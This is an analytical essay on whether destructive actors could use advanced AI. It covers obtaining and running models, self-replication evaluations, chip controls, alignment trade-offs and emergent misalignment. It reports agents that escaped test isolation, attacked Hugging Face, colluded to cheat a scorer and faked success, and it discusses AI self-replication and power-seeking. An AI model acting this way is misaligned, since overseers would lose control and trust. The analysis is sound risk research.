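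The actors may also share an obstacle. Perhaps no AI can give one person the means to kill billions, or perhaps the same safeguard would stop everyone who tried. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that such an obstacle makes p zero for everybody, and a 10 per cent chance that p is 1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the thirty-year risk from 1,000 actors is now about 9.5 per cent, which is less than the 14 per cent for the five states. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would only shorten a civilisation's expected life, which is correct when some actors are more dangerous than others. Uncertainty about a value that all of them share lengthens it, because much of the average then comes from a few possible cases in which catastrophe is nearly certain anyway.

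Bostrom's estimate of the benefit of shrinking the residual rests on similar doubt. He expects that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, whereas in the formula halving N nearly halves a small risk. He thinks a new technology that let an average person kill at least a million people might be about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the remaining half is too few to cause it with the technology that arrives. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halving a number moves it 0.3 of a step. The range from a million deaths to everyone is about four steps, so the chance that halving makes the difference is roughly 7 or 8 per cent.

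Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would be immensely helpful because it would buy time. The number of destructive actors also still matters under Bostrom's reasoning, since ten and ten thousand are three of those tenfold steps apart, which is most of the range.

### Skill and the wish to destroy

People with the skill to cause a catastrophe may hardly ever want one. If Bostrom's rate of one in a million applied equally to the 180,000 experienced authors in Sotos's count, the expected number of destructive actors among them would be about 0.2. It could well be lower, since someone who hates humanity may be less likely to spend ten years working in laboratories with colleagues. The same rate applied to everyone alive gives 8,000 destructive actors. An AI that could replace scientific training would therefore increase the danger far more than any plausible growth in the number of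 people who want mass death.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to have this effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill. He argued that AI would give such a person the capability of a virologist with a doctorate, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. Amodei thinks unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI. But skill and the wish to kill sometimes go together, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him pointing to evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated.

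Averages can also hide the few people who pose most of the risk. One able and determined person with a 1 in 100 chance a year adds as much risk as all 1,000 people in the example. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who learns a technology in order to end civilisation. If that person is certain to succeed, it makes no difference how restrained everyone else is.

### Whether superintelligence is like "easy nukes"

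Humanity may never reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach them, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume this without having an argument for it.

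In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the claim, common in the technology world, that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes and hacking. He had never seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. One reply is that a black ball would come as a surprise, so no trend would precede it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off. But if past trends are such a poor guide, they can't support a high value of p either. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about every technology that might ever exist.

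Ćirković rejects the picture of technological discovery as blind draws from an urn. He wants researchers to map the possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and leave them undeveloped. Nielsen's notes suggest a difficulty with this, since a good map of the black balls would be very useful to a destructive actor. He uses "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage, and says that scientists who wonder whether such recipes exist are strongly tempted to prove that they do. He thinks they should resist, because naming a recipe may be almost enough to produce it.

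Even if black balls exist, superintelligence may not be a Type-1 technology. Glass, metal and batteries are easy to get, but a closely guarded system that needs a lot of expensive hardware would not be. Unlike a battery, a superintelligence might also refuse to work or pursue its own aims. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a, which covers powerful actors with incentives to do something devastating. His example is developers who launch a system before it is safe because a rival might otherwise overtake them. Nielsen calls it a mistake to approach the vulnerable world hypothesis mainly through superintelligence.

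The more plausible connection is that a superintelligence might discover something like "easy nukes". Nielsen observes that dangerous weapons rarely arise by chance and usually come from searches guided by better understanding. A system that understood physics and biology far better than any human does could search much faster. It might find nothing, if no easy recipe for ruin exists. But if it found one, a destructive actor would need only a copy, and guarding the AI afterwards would not help. For a related reason, Nielsen doubts proposals for provably safe AI. He thinks they work only if good people build the superintelligence, and that humanity is in a lot of trouble if bad people start to build their own.

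## Obtaining an advanced AI system and keeping it running

A destructive actor could pay a developer for access to an advanced AI system, run a model that its developer has published, acquire a stolen copy, or build a system from scratch. Building a leading system takes the resources of a large company, but using one is cheap. A cult may well be unable to ever build a superintelligence, but it might still get hold of one.

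### Paying for access

Paying a developer is the easiest way to use most of the best models. The customer needs only an account and a means of payment, because the developer supplies the chips, electricity and engineers. Even long jobs are cheap, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hundred attempts a day for a year would cost about $3.1 million, which is too much for most individuals but not for a rich sect. That price includes failed attempts, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

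A destructive actor using a developer's service remains subject to the developer's control. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. It may also have records that the police can use. But officials disclosed Guy Bartkus's AI chat records only after the Palm Springs bombing, so such records may be more useful for prosecuting attacks than for preventing them.

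A developer can also refuse to sell access. Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting access to their newest models in May 2026, and a company that had a superintelligence might not let any outsider use it.

### Running a published model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, run and alter. A person who runs one of these open-weight models privately has no supplier who could monitor them or cut off their access. AISI points out that the developer cannot recall published copies and that users can remove the safeguards.

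Running costs are lower as well. AISI estimated that the same attempt on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A hundred attempts a day for a year would cost about $1.7 million with GLM-5.2 or $43,000 with V4-Pro. The cheaper model was clearly worse at the task, and even GLM-5.2 typically stalled around the eleventh of 32 steps. Someone willing to wait may not need a data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

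The main limit on this route is that the best published models are weaker than the best private ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best private models since January, up from around three months in 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

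Cyber skills may take longer to spread. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned against applying these figures to other abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, using its own index and a newer model from Z.ai. Because the tests differed, the later figure does not show that the lag had grown.

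These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag would really be nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because the people who run them sometimes rely on outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

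An open-weight model can also match a fairly recent private model while remaining well behind the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a June 2026 comparison in which GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a private model only 3.4 months older, while the best private model scored 60. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month. It did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American assessment, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even so, most of these estimates of the gap are well under a year.

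### Acquiring stolen weights

A destructive actor could steal the weights of a system that its developer never meant to release. The thief would have to get past the security of a company that expects governments to attempt the same theft, or find an insider willing to help. Running the largest models also takes many linked data-centre chips, and without them a stolen superintelligence might be useless.

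An insider who shares the destroyer's beliefs would remove much of the difficulty, but such insiders are probably very rare. If 10,000 people across the industry could copy the weights of a leading model, and Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million applied to them, the chance that at least one of them wanted to destroy civilisation would be about 1 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because someone with that aim might seek a job at an AI company to pursue it.

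Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry about a different kind of insider. Some people in AI companies might release a model's weights because they believe everyone should have unrestricted access to technology. Others might do so because they think AIs should be free, and the paper quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable". Neither belief involves wanting anyone dead, and people who hold them are surely much more common than people who want to end the world. But if one of them put a closed model's weights online, every destructive actor could download a copy. Destructive actors seem more likely to get a closely guarded system this way than by finding a fellow believer on the staff.

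Governments are the other likely thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an American company who visits an adversarial country and cannot leave until they disclose confidential ideas. A government that stole a superintelligence would want to keep it from everyone else, but it would be one more organisation whose security could fail.

### Building a system

Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five models and their scores on Epoch's index. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, rent for $2 an hour and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

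| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Chip rental | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | $29 million | 9 MW |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $690 million | 200 MW |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $92 million | 27 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | $6 million | 2 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $8 million | 2 MW |

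Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the rental figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but the differences are still large. Less than three years after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points more with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly an eighty-sixth of the compute.

Building an advanced AI system is the least plausible way for a small group to obtain one. A rich sect could afford $8 million for chips. Finding engineers would be harder, because their skills are rare and well paid, and the sect would need them either to work willingly for years on a project meant to kill everyone or to stay deceived about its purpose for that long. If the project succeeded, the model would be about as good as ones anybody could already download. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, but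 the first one would probably cost far more than any model in the table.

### Why the lag matters more than the cost of being first

Most of the money in AI goes into being first, but a destructive actor only needs a system good enough for their purpose. If a system could enable one person to kill millions, the hundreds of millions of dollars spent to develop it first would be a barrier only until someone published an equally capable model. If that took four months, the delay would matter little to someone who had already waited ten years for the means.

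Publication would also help every destructive actor at once. Obtaining a capable system is one of the five conditions for a catastrophe, and each actor must meet it separately as long as the system stays private. Once someone publishes an equally capable model, nearly everyone with a suitable computer meets that condition on the same day. The estimated danger from a thousand destructive actors could then rise suddenly, even though none of them had become more skilled or determined.

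But the lag is short only because a few companies choose to release their model weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If they stopped releasing them, or if the Chinese government told them to stop, the lag could grow from months to years. A company might release a good programming assistant but refuse to release a superintelligence, so past releases are weak evidence that a superintelligence would be released too.

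A lag of a few months could also mean a much larger difference in ability if AI systems began to speed up AI research. An 8-point gap over four months means the leaders gain about 2 points a month. If they gained 10 points a month instead, a model four months behind would be 40 points behind, more than the entire difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. A destructive actor might then have a system that was dangerous by today's standards but much weaker than the systems large developers were using for defence.

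### Keeping it running

A person who obtains a system must also keep it working for as long as the plan requires. That takes chips, electricity, money and someone who can fix faults, and all of it has to stay secret. How hard this is depends mostly on scale and time.

Observers disagree about how visible the equipment would be. O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, argued that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes nuclear arms control easier. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite images can easily reveal an undeclared data centre. Both can be right because they have different sizes of operation in mind. A few machines in a garage or a small rented share of a data centre would look like ordinary computer use, but a site that draws 200 megawatts needs a power supply and cooling that are very hard to hide.

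Some attacks would require running the AI only briefly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had produced working attacks on several versions of a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are far less serious than mass killing, but they show that some harmful tasks take little sustained work. If a superintelligence found one of Nielsen's "recipes for ruin", a destructive actor could switch the machine off afterwards, so the need for chips and electricity would hardly limit them.

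A plan that took years would give the group many more chances to fail. Members quarrel, fall in love or lose their faith. Money runs out, landlords ask questions and relatives call the police. If these risks together gave the project a 5 per cent chance of ending each month, a one-month plan would survive 95 per cent of the time, a one-year plan 54 per cent, a three-year plan 16 per cent and a five-year plan 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but any steady monthly risk compounds in the same way, which is one reason small groups have found ambitious plans so hard to complete.

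AI could do in days the research and planning that once took years, which would shorten the time in which a group might be discovered. It could also replace some of the people who might reveal the plan. But it cannot remove every delay, since somebody may still have to obtain materials and do physical work, and those steps can take the longest.

Killing everyone would probably take longer than killing a great many people. Survivors of a first attack would know about the danger, isolate themselves and hunt for those responsible. A group trying to kill everyone might therefore have to keep its AI system running in a damaged world, with failing power grids and no replacement chips. The objection that small groups cannot keep an advanced AI running is a stronger reason to doubt that they could cause extinction than to doubt that they could kill millions in a single attack.

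### Systems that maintain themselves

The objection would be much weaker if an AI could keep itself running. A system that could earn money, rent computers and copy itself onto them would not need loyal engineers, and the police could not stop it by seizing one machine. AISI tests for this with RepliBench, which covers four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. The tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

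AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes rapid progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The best scores for each stage were 80 per cent for obtaining weights, 84 per cent for obtaining computing power, 46 per cent for copying and 70 per cent for staying in place. If each score were the chance of passing that stage, and the stages were independent, a system with the best score in all four would complete the sequence about 22 per cent of the time.

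Even that estimate would be too high for the real world. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions, because its tasks were simplified and a real system would have to complete the whole sequence without being noticed. AISI reasons that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that passes all of them can.

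*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that AI agents had copied a model onto other machines and started working replicas, which could then do the same. The researchers, from the American organisation Palisade Research, used machines with deliberate weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, but it was copying the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, and not its own. A private model cannot copy itself until it or somebody else has obtained its weights. A small version of Qwen, which needed only one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

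Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) quotes the Palisade researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts say they worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control. Both reactions are reasonable. Copying a small model onto a vulnerable test machine is much easier than keeping a superintelligence running on computers whose owners want to remove it. But the Palisade results weaken any argument that depends on a destructive actor always needing a team of technicians.

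A self-maintaining system might not help the person who started it, however. If it could earn enough to cover its running costs and resist being switched off, its owner could do little to correct it when it did something they had not asked for. By December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This was not self-replication, but it makes the earlier finding less reassuring.

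### Denying access

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should concentrate on limiting what "rogue actors" can do, because such actors' intentions are less predictable than those of states. They use the term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, a wider category than people who want mass death. Their proposed controls on chips, model weights and the use of finished systems borrow from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

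Hendrycks and colleagues call the control of chips compute security, and propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and confirm that old ones had been destroyed so that nobody could secretly resell them. A chip can estimate its location from the time signals take to arrive from known points, so it could shut down if it left the permitted country. It could also require regular permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that smugglers would defeat some of these measures, and present them as a supplement to export controls.

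Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from hackers, spies and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the vetting and continuous monitoring of people with access to weapons secrets. They consider it straightforward to fix known software flaws, but much harder to prevent ideological leaks without making research impossible.

AI security covers technical measures that detect and prevent malicious use of a system, modeled on the screening that DNA-synthesis companies do to catch orders for known pathogens. Governments would give AI companies incentives to adopt such measures and to check who their customers are.

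Software spreads much more easily than uranium. Every nuclear bomb needs its own supply of material, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original with its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with biological weapons, where a published "cookbook" would be available for ever.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that software needs hardware. Like enriched uranium, AI chips are physical and very hard to make, and only a few companies can produce the best ones. They also cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They conclude that a group without many chips will not have a very capable AI.

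This is a good reply for training and for any plan that needs thousands of copies of a model to run for years. It is much weaker for someone who wants to run one published model for a few weeks. The correlation also does not show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, as the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 suggests. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of an ability but probably cannot prevent it. AISI similarly thinks safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares for an ability before malicious people can easily use it.

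Compute security also works better against pariah states than against cults. Location checks accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres can detect chips smuggled across a border, but they cannot identify a sect that rents chips legally in Tokyo or California. Such a group would more likely be exposed by a cloud provider's customer checks or by a member who went to the police.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the scheme. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can obtain them and switch off most of the safeguards. In October 2026 AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the benefit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk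 did not cover open models. To keep a dangerous model from destructive actors, governments would have to act before its release, in every country where a developer could publish an equally capable one.

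## Whether the system would do what a destroyer asks

Someone who obtains a superintelligence and the machines to run it must still get it to help. Unlike a rifle, an AI system has tendencies from its training, and these may conflict with the aims of a person who wants mass death. What that person could do with the system depends on whose wishes it follows, if it follows anyone's.

### Four kinds of system

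The system might obey whoever uses it, as most warnings about destructive actors assume. The user says what they want, and the system works out how to achieve it and continues until it succeeds or somebody stops it. The plan can still fail because the physical work is too hard or the defenders are too good, but nothing in the system itself protects everyone else. Because the system obeys completely, it also stops if the user has second thoughts, and works for the police if they take over the controls.

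The system might keep the values its developer gave it and refuse. The destroyer would then have to act without its help, and most plans would fail. A superintelligence that firmly opposed mass killing would be very hard to trick, because it could work out the purpose behind requests that each looked harmless. Everyone else would be safe unless the destroyer could retrain the system or find another one. That safety depends on the developer, because a system loyal to a developer with terrible values would protect nobody.

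A system could also have aims that neither its developer nor its user chose. It might help the user while they were useful, for example because they controlled its power supply, and ignore them afterwards. The user's plan would then have little effect on the outcome. Everyone else might be unharmed, lose control over their future or die, depending on the system's aims and whether people were in its way.

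The system might also obey only in part, as AI systems do now. It might misread an instruction, refuse some requests and accept others, or report success when it had failed. Long plans would be the most likely to fail. If each of twenty steps has a 90 per cent chance of going as the user intended, the chance that all of them do is about 12 per cent. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that with a very powerful AI even a single instance of misuse might be catastrophic. A system that obeys only in part could also harm other people in ways the user never intended.

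### The alignment trade-off

Developers try to align AI with people's wishes so that it doesn't have aims of its own. But the better an AI follows a person's wishes, the more useful it is to someone whose wishes are terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the "AGI alignment tradeoff". They use "AGI" to mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, which is close to superintelligence. They define alignment as a match between the AI's goals and those of some group, which could be its designers, its users or all of humanity.

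They argue that a misaligned AGI might take control of the world away from humanity, while an aligned one would give the people it was aligned with enough power to dominate everybody else. Deliberate misuse seems to require alignment, because people cannot carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably pursue their goals. Many of their examples are about people who want to rule. A dictator needs a system that keeps obeying for years, so the argument applies better to dictators than to people who only want destruction.

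The claim that a misaligned AGI would try to take control depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all have a reason to seek them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an objection from Sharadin, who argues that a moderate amount of power usually serves a goal as well as an extreme amount does. An AI might also do better by working on its goal directly, and trying to take over the world has drawbacks.

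They reply that a system far more capable than humanity would give up little by seeking power. Companies also have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, and more power nearly always helps with such goals. An AI also wouldn't have to choose between working directly on its goal and seeking power. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people look after their health in other ways too.

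Another objection is that an advanced AI might have no consistent goal, only a collection of habits from training that apply in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that any AGI would probably be able to do it, and that planning would reveal the advantages of power. Even a system that couldn't plan might have learned power-seeking habits, because training selects habits that work. They compare building a misaligned AGI to learning that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth, which would be alarming even if every theory about the aliens' motives turned out to be wrong.

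They concede that some misaligned systems would be much less dangerous, such as one with a limited goal that it could finish. A system that ignored its owner and pursued some modest aim would be useless to destructive actors.

Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want, which invites misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that alignment doesn't have to make misuse easier, because a system aligned with everybody whose interests count morally would take the victims' interests into account, leaving no group outside for it to harm. Whether alignment makes misuse easier in practice depends on the techniques developers use and on who else can use them.

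### Which techniques make misuse easier

Most developers train their models on feedback. People, or other AI models, rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty increases the danger from malicious users, because a model without this training would be bad at helping anyone. Training for harmlessness counteracts this danger, but it conflicts with helpfulness, and malicious users exploit the conflict. A small amount of further training can also undo harmlessness training.

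Another technique, representation engineering, directly changes a model's internal activity. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it works equally well for the opposite purposes. It requires access to the model's internals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that mainly developers will be able to use it unless someone publishes or steals the weights. They think a person with stolen weights is effectively in the developer's position. That person could then use the same methods to give a murderer's goals to an AI that its developer had carefully aligned with all of humanity.

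Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where an AI's goals match its user's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where the AI's goals change along with the user's. They expect dynamic alignment to allow more sophisticated misuse, which is probably true for a government or a criminal business. Someone with the fixed aim of killing everyone might need only static alignment, as long as the AI's goals still matched theirs until the plan was complete.

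A superintelligence could be both aligned and hard to misuse if resisting misuse were one of its stable goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect such a system to resist successfully most of the time, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But customers want an assistant that does as they ask, and many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after training. If a developer can correct a system's goals, someone who steals it may be able to replace them. Making the system impossible to redirect would keep a cult from changing its goals, but would also prevent the developer from fixing a mistake in them.

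They are more hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Robustness makes a system harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over its goals. They also favour non-technical measures, such as easing the race between companies and states, because these could lower the risks of both misuse and misalignment. They call their conclusions about particular techniques speculative because the field is young and may soon use different ones.

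### Whether a cult could control what a laboratory cannot

Sceptics can answer that alignment is a very hard problem and that a sect is unlikely to solve it before the leading laboratories do. An incident at OpenAI supports them. In July 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking skills on computers isolated from the internet. The models got past the isolation, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

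OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In their summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it handled its own inquiry.

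OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. Staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. A cult with a few engineers and no security team would presumably notice even less.

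But the agents did not turn against their assigned task. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test. The investigators found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the group went ahead. OpenAI failed to control the means they used. A developer needs an AI to pursue the right goal and stay within limits, but a person who wants everyone dead has few limits to impose.

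One of the faults OpenAI identified might even suit a destroyer. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

Other faults would damage almost any plan. An AI that learns to seek a good score may fake success, and the investigators found deliberately false output in more than 7 per cent of the agents' records they examined. The false entries were easy to spot, but a sect without trained scientists might not be able to tell a working plan from a convincing fake. The agents also attracted attention, which a murderer who needed secrecy would have to avoid. By 4 July they had overloaded a shared service so badly that it stopped working, which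 prompted a security response.

The agents were also inconsistent. Some abandoned their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, and some disrupted each other's work. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to pass a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform, so the attacks gained them nothing. A destructive actor who gave a large group of agents one goal might find many of them working on something else a week later.

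The incident therefore gives sceptics good reason to doubt that a cult could direct a long and secret project. It is weaker evidence that a cult could not get an AI to do any harm. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models were far from superintelligent, so nobody knows whether a much more capable system would have the same faults.

A cult that obtained a finished system would also find most of the work of making it follow instructions already done, because developers spend heavily on this. Developers must make one model serve millions of people while refusing a small number of dangerous requests, whereas a destructive actor needs it to follow only one person and does not care whether it is polite, fair or honest with anybody else. The cult's main difficulty would be redirecting a system that somebody else had aligned, which could be much easier than aligning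 one from the beginning.

### Whether harmful training makes a model malicious

Research on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, suggests that redirecting a model can be easy but imprecise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

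Later experiments produced the effect in many other models and with other kinds of training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial material raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from zero to about 41 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced this to between 21 and 24 per cent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) calls the effect "an easy path for bad actors" to misalign a model broadly, but notes that other researchers have found several quick ways to realign one.

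After a little harmful training, a model tends to answer less maliciously the further a question is from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested twelve combinations of several models and four sets of harmful training data. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal activity. The average correlation between this distance and the malice of the later answers was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew.

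Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This alone reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. They reject the popular explanation that the model switches entirely to an evil persona. Their scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters, but random scoring errors would be more likely to hide such a strong pattern than to create it.

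Two models that look equally misaligned may behave quite differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall score misbehaved in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to produce models that sought control and violated privacy, while training on bad advice produced harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task changes behaviour outside it.

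A generally malicious model would not necessarily obey a destructive actor. The model trained on insecure code also told users to electrocute themselves, and a similar system might deceive or harm the person who had retrained it. These experiments also measure answers to questions, and a model that argues for human eradication in one reply may have no tendency to work towards it for months. Most of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers did not count as misaligned. The research supports the view that a small group could remove an AI's good behaviour, but it gives much less reason to think they could make the AI reliably serve their plan.

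### Releasing a system that nobody controls

An AI too unreliable to be useful to a dictator might still be good enough for someone who wants everyone dead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that people could cause mass destruction by releasing a powerful AI to act on its own, even if nobody told it to harm humanity. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, similarly wrote that a dangerous AI need not be hostile, and that "it is sufficient for it to be neutral to our needs".

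In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio (2023) thinks the fastest route to an AI that harms much of humanity is for a skilled person to build one for that purpose. He calls such people "genocidal humans" and lists anger, hatred, cults and psychotic episodes among their possible motives. He expects people to be able to give advanced AI goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could dictate a murderous one. The goal could be dangerous even if the AI understood it imperfectly. Bengio contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes a lot of money and expertise to build and destroys only one city or region. His argument assumes that the method for building a superintelligence becomes public and the necessary hardware is widely available.

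In April 2023, an anonymous YouTuber who wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity built a program called ChaosGPT to try, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023). The crude attempt used a modified version of Auto-GPT, which let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. ChaosGPT's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Know Your Meme recounts that it looked up nuclear weapons, tried and failed to recruit other AI tools, and posted on Twitter.

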